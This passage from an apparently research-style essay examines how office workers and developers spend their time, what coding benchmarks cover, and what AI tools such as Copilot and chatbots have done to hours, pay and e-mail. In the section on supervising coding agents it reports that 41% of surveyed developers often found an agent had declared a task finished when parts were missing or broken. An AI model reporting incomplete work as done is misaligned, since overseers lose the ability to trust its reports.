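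Administration takes up much of the rest. In *Time utilization and perceived psychosocial work environment among staff* (2018), 350 employees of Swedish primary care centres reported how they spent their time for two weeks. The physicians spent 36% of it on direct work with patients, 34% on indirect work and 4% on pauses. Documentation was the largest part of indirect work for the staff as a whole. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, a newer study of 20 emergency department shifts, physicians spent more than a third of the shift at a computer. Hospital software records suggest that they did another one to two hours of computer work after the shift.

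The largest set of logs covers managers and other office staff in many occupations. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used records from Microsoft's office software for 7,137 people at 66 large firms. Before the firms introduced an AI assistant, these workers averaged 11.7 hours a week on e-mail and 5.2 hours in video meetings. This adds up to about 42% of a 40-hour week, without counting chat, phone calls or meetings in person. The firms picked people who used this software heavily, so the average office worker probably spends less time on e-mail and video meetings.

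The communication figures for these occupations aren't directly comparable, because in some jobs talking to people is part of the work itself. A developer's conversation with a colleague about a bug is logged as collaboration, while a Swedish nurse's phone call with a patient is recorded as direct patient work. Such calls made up 43% of the nurses' direct patient time.

### How much of a developer's day coding benchmarks test

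Developers have the most detailed log and the most benchmarks, so they are the best group for comparing the two. The table compares the log with SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks.

| Activity in the log | Share of recorded time | Does SWE-bench test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 21.0% | Yes |
| E-mail | 14.5% | No |
| Remote desktop, purpose unknown | 12.0% | Possibly |
| Work-related browsing | 11.4% | Partly |
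| Other, including breaks and file handling | 11.4% | Mostly not |
| Reading and writing documents | 6.6% | Partly |
| Planned meetings | 6.5% | No |
| Browsing unrelated to work | 5.9% | No |
| Planning | 4.8% | No |
| Informal meetings | 3.4% | No |
| Reviewing other people's code | 1.3% | No |
| Version control | 0.7% | Mostly not |
| Using the debugger | 0.4% | Yes |

On a narrow reading, SWE-bench matches only coding and debugging, which took 21.4% of the developers' time. Fixing a bug also requires looking things up, so it is fair to add work-related browsing, which raises the total to about 33%. The total would be 45% if the developers also spent all their remote desktop time on code. The 21 developers in the 2026 study estimated that writing code, debugging and running tests took 53% of their time. Coding benchmarks therefore resemble between about a fifth and about half of a developer's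 work, depending on the method and the categories.

The categories also separate activities that belong to the same task. The most common pattern in the log was a quick switch to e-mail in the middle of coding. Developers made some of these switches while waiting for a program to build, but in others they may have been looking for the task description. SWE-bench includes that description in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to look for it.

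### An AI assistant in 66 firms

Dillon and colleagues collected their office logs for a randomised experiment that ran from September 2023 to October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their e-mail, documents and video meetings. It could summarise an e-mail thread, draft a reply or list the decisions made in a meeting. The other half worked without it, and the researchers compared the two groups for about six months. The researchers could see how long workers used each program but not what the workers wrote.

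| Hours per week, except the last row | Before Copilot | Effect of being offered Copilot | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Word documents | 1.63 | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

E-mail time fell by 31% among regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers estimated this effect using the random offer of Copilot, because keen users may differ from everyone else in other ways. The two e-mail estimates imply that the offer turned about 36% of people into regular users. If the whole saving of 1.29 hours came from those people, each saved about 3.6 hours (1.29 ÷ 0.36). This figure is too high if occasional users saved some time too.

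The way the software measures e-mail time may also inflate the saving. A session continues until the worker has gone 15 minutes without opening another message. Someone who opens six messages ten minutes apart therefore logs at least 50 minutes of e-mail, while someone who reads the same six in a row might log ten. Copilot users bunched their e-mail into fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may reflect a change in when they read it. That change is still useful to them, since regular users gained almost four hours a week in e-mail-free blocks of at least half an hour and answered about as many threads as before.

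Time in meetings didn't fall, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. The margin of error for regular users rules out a drop of more than about two minutes a week.

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that if AI makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them or move other work into them, which would cancel out any time saved. Their companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), gives the example of extra brainstorming sessions. The second is that workers can change how they handle their inboxes without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone who attends to agree. The researchers favour the second explanation because they found no shift in the kinds of meetings people attended that would suggest a new use for them. Workers offered Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early,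 which a person can also decide to do alone.

Shared documents are a partial exception. Documents that a regular Copilot user led and at least one colleague also edited took about nine days to finish instead of twelve, while documents written alone took as long as before. The researchers suggest people used Copilot to keep up with their colleagues' edits. One person can do that without colleagues changing how they work, so AI can speed up shared work when the change doesn't need anyone else's consent.

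The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a whole department has the tool. For the median worker, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. Workers with more such colleagues didn't change their meetings either, but even in that group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it. People's employer predicted their use of Copilot better than their previous work habits did. In firms with high use, a larger share of users used it in meetings, so the meeting features may be more useful when several people have them. The tools tested are also at least two generations behind those of 2026, although better meeting summaries still wouldn't give anyone the authority to cancel a meeting.

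### Dividing O\*NET's tasks into execution and evaluation

Judgment is harder to time than meetings because a time log looks the same whether someone is weighing a decision or daydreaming. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, looked for judgment in O\*NET's task statements rather than in logs. In the paper, execution means producing something or carrying out an action, such as drafting, calculating or installing, while evaluation means judging or deciding, such as checking, diagnosing or approving.

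A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given 19,265 task statements without their occupations and scored each from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. The score depends on the main mental act in the task, regardless of whether the work is routine. A complex, non-standard heart operation scores 90 because the surgeon is mainly executing, while inspecting every weld against a specification scores 12. In a separate run, Claude scored whether a leading AI model could do each task to a professional standard, leaving aside whether the law or an employer would allow it.

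| O\*NET task statement | Execution score | AI capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute payment schedules | 95 | 95 |
| Clean shelves, counters, and tables | 100 | 2 |
| Review manuscripts for publication in books and professional journals | 5 | 82 |
| Observe nurses and visit patients to ensure proper nursing care | 10 | 5 |

To check the execution scores, four people rated a random sample of 200 statements without seeing the model's answers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.806 with the average of the four. The raters agreed much less with one another, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs and a typical difference of 24 points on the same statement. Gan also compared each rater and the model with the average of the other three raters, and the model came closer every time. The model is therefore a good substitute for a panel of human raters, but many statements may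 have no correct score.

In white-collar occupations the average execution score is 62, which leaves 38 for evaluation. Accountants and auditors score 43 and insurance underwriters 30, so by this measure their jobs consist mostly of judging. These scores are averages over task statements, with core tasks counted twice, and don't show how many hours anyone spends on judgment. They probably also understate how much judgment the work involves. A surgeon makes decisions throughout an operation, but with a score of 90, nearly all of that work is counted as execution.

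Among white-collar occupations, those with more evaluation tended to score somewhat higher on AI capability, and those with more execution somewhat lower (a correlation of −0.35). This doesn't support the idea that AI can execute but not judge. The capability scores call for caution, though, because a language model produced them from one-line descriptions. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge inspect real freelance projects, the AI passed more than twice as many as people did. AI is also better at some kinds of evaluation than others. For example, it is much better at checking a text for spelling than at deciding whether a client would accept an architect's model.

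Gan assumes in the model that some evaluation will stay with people however capable AI becomes, because someone has to certify the result and take responsibility for it. That assumption is about law and institutions, so capability scores can't test it. Employment data also don't show AI shifting work from execution to evaluation. Employment has grown more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations since at least 2012, and the trend didn't change after 2022.

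### The time it takes to instruct and check AI

Using AI creates new judgment work, since someone has to say what is wanted and decide whether the result is good enough. In GDPval, professionals took more than a quarter as long to review a model's deliverable as to do the task by hand. The best measurement from real work is METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked with AI step by step instead of handing over whole tasks. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code.

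Studies from 2026 suggest that developers' effort has shifted toward reviewing code, though the studies rely on what developers report. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of participants said in the second survey that they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the survey's six development tasks on which participants didn't report spending less time on average. Some had become less careful about checking code, while others found that it took more and more of their time. One said their time now went on checking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure, or made up.

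In a 40-hour week divided as in the 2018 log, a developer would spend 8.4 hours coding and about half an hour reviewing other people's code. If AI halved the coding time, reviewing could grow to about nine times its old length before it used up the 4.2 hours saved. But a developer who writes code by hand checks it along the way, and the log records that time as coding. With an agent, this checking becomes a separate task, done on code the developer has never seen.

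Supervising coding agents is also demanding. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding. Almost as many said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents, and of not knowing whether the output was correct and complete. And 41% often found that an agent had declared a task finished when parts were missing or broken. Even so, 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

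Figures on total AI use don't show how much time workers spend instructing AI and checking its output. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a Google Cloud survey of about 5,000 developers in which the median was two hours a day working with AI tools, but that total combines instructing, waiting, reading and checking. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) uses exact records of how much text 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains exchanged with coding agents over five weeks. When an engineer's use doubled from one week to another, the number of code changes they submitted rose by only about 10%. The rest of the extra use could be checking and failed attempts, or useful work that never becomes code. The records don't distinguish between these possibilities, and they don't include the engineers' own time.

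If AI produces drafts faster than people can check them, the share that anyone checks will fall. Gan writes this share as

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* ÷ *L*

where *m* is the share of checking that a machine can do, *V* is the time people have for checking, and *L* is the time they would need to do all the checking that a machine can't. The formula applies when *V* is smaller than *L*. Suppose software can do 20% of the checking and people have half the time they need for the rest. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If AI then doubles the number of drafts and the staff stays the same, it falls to 40%.

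People can also respond by checking everything less thoroughly. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, each paper has received about four reviews since 2021 despite rising submissions. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Gan also suggests that if people learn to judge work by doing it, a firm that gives junior work to AI may run short of good reviewers a decade or more later. We don't yet have the data to test this.

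### Whether coordination sets a fixed limit

One simple argument is that coordination limits how much AI can raise productivity. If e-mail and meetings take 42% of an office worker's week and AI can't shorten them, an AI that did everything else instantly would let the worker do at most 2.4 times as much (1 ÷ 0.42). For the developers in the 2018 log, who spent 24.4% of their time collaborating, the limit would be about four times as much.

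The Copilot experiment shows that the limit can rise. Taking 3.6 hours off the office worker's 16.9 hours of e-mail and meetings raises it from 2.4 to 3. Dividing the work among fewer people would make a larger difference. A team of five in which everyone has to coordinate with everyone else has ten pairs of people to keep aligned. If AI allows three people to do the same work, there are only three pairs. Many status meetings and handover notes would also disappear, since they exist because one person couldn't do the whole job.

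Agents can also answer some of the questions people would otherwise ask their colleagues. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used agents to catch up on code changes after paternity leave, which might otherwise have taken up several colleagues' time. In 89% of survey responses about an agent from JetBrains technical staff, the respondent had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning. People have therefore begun to use agents for parts of the working day that coding benchmarks don't test.

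But each agent also needs someone to coordinate it. In the study of agent oversight, the longer runs lasted 15 to 25 minutes. A developer with four agents that each take 20 minutes would have a result to check every five minutes on average, throughout the day. The three people in the smaller team would have fewer colleagues to keep up with but a dozen agents to coordinate. The developers who found it demanding to track changes across sessions and agents were describing this kind of work. Whether the total amount of coordination goes up or down depends on how often agents need attention, and nobody has yet logged a team's working days before and after such a change.

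Some coordination doesn't come from dividing the work. A client has to approve a design because they are paying for it, and two departments have to negotiate a budget because each wants the money. A doctor has to explain an operation to the patient who will undergo it. AI could prepare for all of these conversations and shorten them, but a team of one person and a hundred agents would still have to hold them.

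## What happens to the time that AI saves

A worker who saves an hour by using AI may start another task, go home early, or wait for an approval that would have held up the work anyway. Danish workers who use AI chatbots report saving about 3% of their working time, yet payroll records show no resulting change in their hours or pay. Much of the saved time seems to go to other work. Some may become slack, which surveys and payrolls record poorly.

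### Idle time, waiting and reserve capacity

Slack takes three forms:

- Idle time is when a worker could be working but isn't, such as during a long chat about last night's football.
- Waiting is when a worker can't continue until someone else acts, such as a lawyer who needs a client's signature.
- Reserve capacity is time that an employer leaves unfilled on purpose, so that someone is free when work arrives unexpectedly. A hospital that keeps a surgeon on call is paying for reserve capacity.

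An employer can fill idle time without delaying anyone else, but filling reserve capacity makes other people wait. Time spent waiting gets shorter only if the person holding things up acts sooner.

*Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2016) has the best US figures on idle time. It uses American Time Use Survey diaries from 2003 to 2012. The survey records where people are, so the researchers could add up the time employees spent at the workplace on activities other than work. Across 35,548 diaries, employees averaged about 8 hours and 20 minutes a day at the workplace. They spent 34 minutes of that, or nearly 7%, not working, and about half of this non-work time was spent eating. A third of employees reported no non-work time, and the rest averaged just over 50 minutes.

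These 34 minutes leave out most slack of the other two kinds, because the survey counts waiting for work-related reasons as work, and a receptionist at a quiet desk would probably call that time work too. The figure also relies on people telling an interviewer that they weren't working, and it omits lunches eaten away from the workplace.

Workers are sometimes idle because there isn't enough to do. Burda and colleagues found that employees spent more of their workday not working in places and periods with high unemployment. The difference between the lowest and highest state unemployment rates, about 2% and 14%, was roughly six minutes a day. Fewer people reported idle time in recessions, perhaps because they feared for their jobs, but those who did report it had more. Firms often keep staff through a temporary fall in demand because hiring and training replacements later would cost more.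 If AI speeds up the work in such a firm, employees run out of work sooner.

### Why an employer might want unfilled time

A simple queue shows what reserve capacity is worth. Suppose one manager approves purchase requests, which arrive at random times. The manager handles them in order and takes an hour over each on average, though some take much longer than others. Let ρ be the manager's utilisation, the share of working time that the requests fill. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time before the manager starts on a request is

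average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average handling time

| Utilisation | Unfilled hours in a 40-hour week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 80% | 8 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 4 | 9 hours |
| 95% | 2 | 19 hours |

A request waits half a working day when the manager is busy 80% of the time, and more than two days at 95%. The firm gets six more hours of work a week from the manager, but everyone who sends a request waits nearly five times as long. Requests arrive at random and sometimes come in bunches, and a manager with eight free hours a week can clear a backlog that a manager with two free hours will carry into the next week.

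AI can shorten or lengthen this queue. If it cuts the time the manager spends on each request by 10%, utilisation falls from 95% to 85.5% and the average wait drops from 19 hours to about 5. If AI instead helps the staff, and they send 4% more requests to a manager who works at the old speed, utilisation rises to 98.8% and the average wait eventually settles at about 82 hours, or two working weeks. A small time saving is therefore worth far more at the bottleneck than elsewhere, where it can lengthen the queue.

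How long people wait for the manager also depends on what fills the free time. They wait no longer than before if the manager spends it on reading that can stop the moment a request arrives, but they wait longer if the manager spends it in meetings.

### A five-hour report that takes three weeks

Suppose an analyst spends four hours drafting a report and three managers each spend 20 minutes reading it, for a total of five hours of work. The report reaches the client after three weeks, or 120 working hours, because it waits in inboxes for the other 115.

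Suppose AI halves the time a firm spends drafting a client's report, from four hours to two. The total work falls from five hours to three, a saving of 40%, but the client gets the report after 118 working hours instead of 120. Even instant drafting would bring delivery forward by only half a day. Dropping one approval that usually takes a week would bring it forward by a week without any AI.

The analyst can still use the two hours to write a second report, but that helps only if someone wants one, and it adds to the three managers' queues. Delivery speeds up only if the waits get shorter, as they may have for the shared documents in the Copilot experiment.

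A translation agency with a backlog would deliver sooner if its translators worked faster, but a planning department that has to leave every application open for public comment for a month would not finish sooner if its staff did. A test that measures only how much faster AI completes a task can't show which of these situations an employer is in.

### Danish workers' hours and pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace saved time into payroll records. Working with Statistics Denmark, the researchers surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. The latest round, from late 2024, drew responses from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked each response to the worker's monthly pay, hours and occupation through December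 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

People who had used chatbots at work saved an average of about 3% of their working hours (2.8% in an earlier version of the study). The average ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals, with software developers at 5.6%. The researchers estimated these figures from how often people said they used a chatbot and how much time they said it saved on a day of use. They counted any answer between 15 minutes and an hour as 37.5 minutes, which is 7.8% of an eight-hour day for someone who uses a chatbot daily but 1.6% of the working week for someone who uses it once a week. The averages are low partly because many of these people use chatbots only occasionally.

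Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users in the same occupation. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable workers, but the gap predated ChatGPT. After its launch, the two groups' pay and recorded hours moved together. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The researchers also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or who reported saving more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change their total hours or their share of young workers either.

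The 2% limit means that the study would have detected an effect if users had turned the whole 3% time saving into higher pay, but could easily have missed one if they had turned only a third of it into pay. The workers' own answers suggest that the true effect is close to zero, since 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Recorded hours are also an imperfect measure of time worked. A salaried clerk who uses a saved hour to leave early or read the news will usually have the same hours on the payroll as before. Finding no change in recorded hours is therefore weak evidence about whether workers gained free time.

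When Humlum and Vestergaard asked people who had saved time what they did with it, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% each reported taking more breaks or more leisure. Respondents could give several answers, and the percentages count people rather than minutes, so a worker who saved an hour and spent ten minutes of it on another task would be among the 85%.

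Some of the other work exists only because of AI. About 17% of users in workplaces with active chatbot policies had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% of users in workplaces without them. Reviewing AI output and making sure AI use follows the rules made up about 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into existing workflows made up another 26%. AI had also created new work for 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, mostly because their students were using it.

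One payroll outcome did change. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's launch, especially IT support or clerical work. This could mean that chatbots help people qualify for new jobs, or that people who have just started a job find chatbots more useful. The earnings of those who moved grew quickly, but too few people moved to affect the average.

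The Danish results apply to the tools of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than the 2026 models. Nobody has yet published a comparable payroll study of the newer models.

### How much time US workers say they save

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 survey, 55% of U.S. workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, such as writing, finding information or coding. The Bureau asked those who had used it in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it.

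| Answer | Share of last week's AI users |
|---|---|
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |
| No time saved | 10% |
| Less than one hour saved | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The Bureau didn't publish an average, but these answers imply an average saving of a little under two hours a week if the top group saved about five hours each. That group would then account for about two-fifths of all the time saved. Since 30% of workers who use AI at work hadn't used it that week, only about 39% of all workers had any savings to report. Averaged over all workers, the saving is around 40 minutes a week per worker, or slightly under 2% of a 40-hour week.

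Another survey, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives nearly the same answer. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, generative AI saved 2.2% of all US working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024. Both surveys ask people to imagine the same week without AI, which is hard to do accurately, as METR's 2025 trial with developers showed. Many people may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, and the hours that work would have taken without AI are not hours saved.

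The total is small partly because workers use AI for so little of their week. The FRED Blog reports that, in the same survey, workers used generative AI in 6.3% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026. If the 2.2% saving came from those hours, that work would have taken 8.5% of hours without AI, so AI made it about 1.35 times as fast. The other 94% of working hours took as long as before. Total savings could therefore grow a good deal if people used AI for more of the week, even if the models did not improve.

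### Whether using AI makes people work longer

Several studies find that people who use AI work more. It's hard to tell whether AI is the reason, since busy people may be more likely to use it.

The largest gap comes from ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring employees' computers. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 9,100 employees at over 450 companies between April and September 2026. People who didn't use AI were active for 7.6 hours a day, and heavy users were active for 48 to 90 minutes longer. In its report for the previous year, ActivTrak (2025) found that AI users' days were 8 minutes longer, but that figure covered all users, not just heavy ones.

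A comparison like this can't separate the effect of using AI from differences in who uses it. People with heavy workloads have more reason to try AI and more occasions to use it. Employees who spend part of the day away from a screen will have fewer active hours and less use for a chatbot. Researchers found that the pay gap between users and non-users in Denmark, which had looked like an effect of AI, already existed in earlier years. The gap in hours could also predate AI use.

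ActivTrak says it also followed 10,584 users at 376 companies for 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Comparing the same people before and after removes fixed differences between users and non-users. Fortune (2026) reports that time spent on e-mail doubled, that no category of activity shrank, and that the average stretch of focused work became 9% shorter. But people may start using AI when they begin a new project or take on a bigger role, which would increase their e-mail anyway. The randomised Copilot experiment, in which e-mail time fell, is much better evidence of AI's effect on e-mail, at least for an assistant built into the inbox.

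*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI lengthens the workday, using the American Time Use Survey from 2004 to 2023. The researchers rated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its task descriptions with AI patents. Compared with before ChatGPT's launch, people in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 3.75 more hours a week relative to people in one at the 25th. The researchers suggest this is because AI makes an extra hour of work more productive and makes workers easier to monitor. They also found longer hours where workers had few other employers to choose from, and so had little power to turn higher productivity into free time.

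An effect of 3.75 hours a week is implausibly large for AI use alone. In the third quarter of 2024, only 28% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, and use in 2023 was probably lower. If 30% of workers in the more exposed occupation used AI and nobody in the less exposed one did, each user would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week to produce that average. Employers could have lengthened hours for non-users too, but other changes in the labour market seem more likely to explain much of the difference. The sample also includes unemployed people, classified by their last job, so an occupation's average week gets longer when more of its people find work.

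A study at one company suggests how AI could lengthen the workday. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 observing and interviewing people at a US technology firm with 200 employees. According to Counts, they found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) quotes their account of people running several agents at once and reviving long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. The study has no comparison group, and people at this kind of firm tend to be keen on new tools. Still, it describes a mechanism that the larger datasets can't show, in which people start more tasks because starting them is quick, and someone still has to finish each one.

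These studies make it plausible that AI lengthens some people's workdays, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much. Only the Danish study follows actual users and comparable non-users from before ChatGPT, and it finds no change in paid hours. Its records wouldn't include unpaid evening work, so they could also have shown no change for employees at the firm the Berkeley researchers studied.

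### Speeding up work that seems pointless

Saved time adds nothing to output if the worker uses it to do more of something nobody needs. To find out which tasks workers see that way, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues collected 620 ratings from 202 US workers on 171 computer-based O\*NET tasks for *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026). The ratings used five statements adapted from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", covering, for example, whether a task felt pointless, whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it, and whether the worker did it only for appearances.

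The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted to hand it to AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in a task's pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point increase, on a five-point scale, in workers' desire to have AI do the whole task. Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. Tasks with high pointlessness scores were mostly routine or administrative, such as processing loan applications. Planning fundraising events and working out lessons with other teachers scored low.

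If AI is used where workers most want it, it will first speed up the tasks they consider least useful. Suppose an employee spends four hours a week on a status report that no one reads. If AI writes it in a minute, a survey would record about four hours saved, or a tenth of the work week. But the firm's output stays the same unless the employee does something useful with those hours, and cancelling the report would have freed them without AI. Faster drafting could even make matters worse if it leads managers to ask for more reports.

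But a task that seems pointless to the person doing it may matter to someone else. Applicants care whether a bank processes their loans, and a compliance record that goes unread for years becomes important when a regulator asks for it. Ghia and colleagues make this point and don't recommend abolishing the tasks. They didn't measure what the tasks contribute or ask how long each one takes, and their score mixes doubts about a task's usefulness with embarrassment about doing it. Their results show where workers would welcome AI, but not how much working time goes to tasks that produce nothing.

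### Why the measured effects are small

Idle time could absorb all of the savings in the Danish study without anyone noticing. The savings were three per cent, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour day. If idle time in Denmark resembles the American figure, it would only have to grow from 34 minutes a day to 48. Few users said they took more breaks or leisure, which counts against this explanation, though people may not like to admit doing so. The answer options also didn't include waiting, so a worker who finished a draft early and then waited longer for a reply could not report it.

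The idea that workers used the saved time for other work has better direct support, because most users say they did this. It would explain why hours didn't fall, but it would explain why pay and employment didn't change only if the other work was worth little or the firm kept the gains. In an interview reported in *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*, Humlum says that time saved on e-mail won't raise earnings much if workers can't take on anything else of value. He adds that some of the gains may go to firms, whose profits the study couldn't observe.

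The savings may also be too small to stand out in productivity data. In the US figures, the share of hours saved grew by about half a percentage point a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. Even if workers had turned every saved minute into output, this would have added only about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons.

Finally, the gains could be real but missing from records of pay and hours. About half of the Danish users said chatbots improved the quality of their work, but a teacher's clearer feedback or a clerk's better letter doesn't raise anyone's pay or change their hours. The study's summary, RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, warns that payroll data miss changes inside firms, while surveys may overstate AI's reach because reported savings don't always lead to changes in pay or employment.

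The evidence from Denmark in 2024 best fits small time savings that workers mostly spent on other tasks. Some of the saved time probably became slack, but nobody has measured how much. Unmeasured gains in quality are also possible, but so far the only evidence for them is what users say about their own work. The explanation that the savings are too small to detect will weaken as AI use grows. If workers came to save 10% of their hours, but pay, employment and output still didn't change, one of the other explanations would have to be right.

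### Data that would separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by measuring time and output together, because each explanation predicts a different combination of results. A firm would give AI to randomly chosen teams and record, for teams with and without it, how long tasks take, how much of the day is slack, and how much work gets finished.

| What happens to the savings | Time per task | Slack | Finished work, adjusted for quality |
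|---|---|---|---|
| They become slack | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
| They go to other useful work | Falls | Unchanged | Rises |
| They go to work of little value | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Workers only believe they saved time | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If finished work rises while pay, recorded hours and official output figures stay the same, the statistics are missing a real gain.

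To measure slack, researchers could use the same randomly timed messages as for time shares, adding an answer for workers who are keeping themselves free for urgent work. Some of the messages should go out in the evening to catch unpaid work. To check whether faster drafting just makes documents wait longer, researchers could use the firm's records of when one person finishes a document and the next person opens it. They should also record how quickly teams respond to urgent requests, because a team that fills its reserve capacity will look more productive until something unexpected happens. To measure quality, they could ask the people who receive the work to grade it without knowing which team had AI.

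Such an experiment would have to be large. In the Danish data, changes in individual earnings have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, even among similar workers. If output varied as much, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3% difference, and about 14,000 for a 1% difference. Assigning AI to whole teams instead of individuals would raise these numbers, because teammates' output tends to rise and fall together. Measuring each team's output for several months before it gets AI would lower them.

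## How to weight and build an evaluation that matches a job

Few employers could run an experiment with thousands of people, and the models would have changed by the time it finished. With a well-designed evaluation, employers could learn sooner and more cheaply what AI would do for a particular job. Its designers have to decide which of the job's tasks to test, how much weight to give each, and what standard the work has to meet.

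### Hours, wages, importance, wishes and bottlenecks

Researchers have not agreed on how to weight tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list ten earlier methods for turning figures about tasks into a figure for an occupation, and only five aim to measure time.

The case for weighting tasks by hours is that employers pay for time and AI is supposed to save it. An hours-weighted score is also easy to interpret, as the chance that AI could do an acceptable job of the task a worker is doing at a random minute of the working day.

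Wages are useful for comparing occupations. A surgeon's hour costs more than a receptionist's, so anyone estimating AI's effect on the whole economy has reason to count it for more. GDPval chose its occupations by their total wages. Within one job, weighting tasks by wages adds nothing to weighting them by time, because an employee usually earns the same for every hour.

Importance ratings can give weight to short tasks that matter a lot, such as checking a drug's dose. O\*NET already has these ratings for most occupations. In January 2026 Anthropic used task importance, together with Claude's success rates, to estimate how much of each occupation Claude could perform. But O\*NET doesn't define "importance" for the workers who rate tasks, and on its five-point scale a task can count at most five times as much as another, even if it takes fifty times as long.

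Another option is to ask workers which tasks they want to hand over and give those tasks more weight. Workers know which parts of the job are tedious, and they are more likely to use a tool that takes over work they dislike. But these weights can favour tasks that contribute little, since workers are keenest to hand over the ones they consider pointless.

The last option is to weight each task by how much it delays the rest of the work. For the report that took five hours of work but spent most of three weeks in managers' inboxes, the approvals would get a lot of weight and the drafting very little. These weights go out of date quickly, since fixing one bottleneck usually makes another task the slowest.

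### One job under three weightings

Suppose an insurance company tests an AI on its claims officers' four tasks. The table shows how often the officers' manager would accept the AI's work on each task, followed by three sets of weights. The handover column shows officers' votes for the one task they would most like to give up. The delay column shows how a typical claim's waiting time is split among the tasks.

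| Task | AI work accepted | Share of hours | Share of handover votes | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reports | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Phone claimants | 40% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Check documents | 90% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Settle disputed claims | 20% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| **Weighted score** | | **58%** | **80%** | **36%** |

The AI's results are the same in every column, but its score ranges from 36% to 80%, and a company selling the AI could truthfully advertise the 80%. The hours column is the best guide to how much staff time the AI could affect. The handover votes suggest how welcome it would be, and the delay column suggests whether customers would get their money sooner.

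The simplest protection is to publish the result for each task, so that readers can apply their own weights. Mouchel and colleagues did something similar for exposure ratings by storing every answer their models gave, which let them recalculate each headline figure under other assumptions without rerunning the models. They recommend publishing the results of any exposure index used for policy under those other assumptions too.

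### Tasks whose value has little to do with their length

OpenAI researchers Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) considered weighting a benchmark of personal errands by time but decided against it. In *LifeVal*, they argue that for consumer tasks "time spent is often a poor proxy for value". For example, choosing health insurance takes an evening but can affect a family's finances for a year. People spend a third of the day sleeping, which a digital assistant can't do for them.

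Yang and colleagues instead asked more than 3,800 Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant that couldn't do physical work. Each person saw 30 kinds of activity and estimated the most they would have paid for help with each one during 2025. The answers implied a total of about $1.7 trillion a year across 148 categories, and the researchers used them to decide which tasks to collect. These answers are guesses about a product that doesn't exist, and the researchers acknowledge that they depend on how people picture it.

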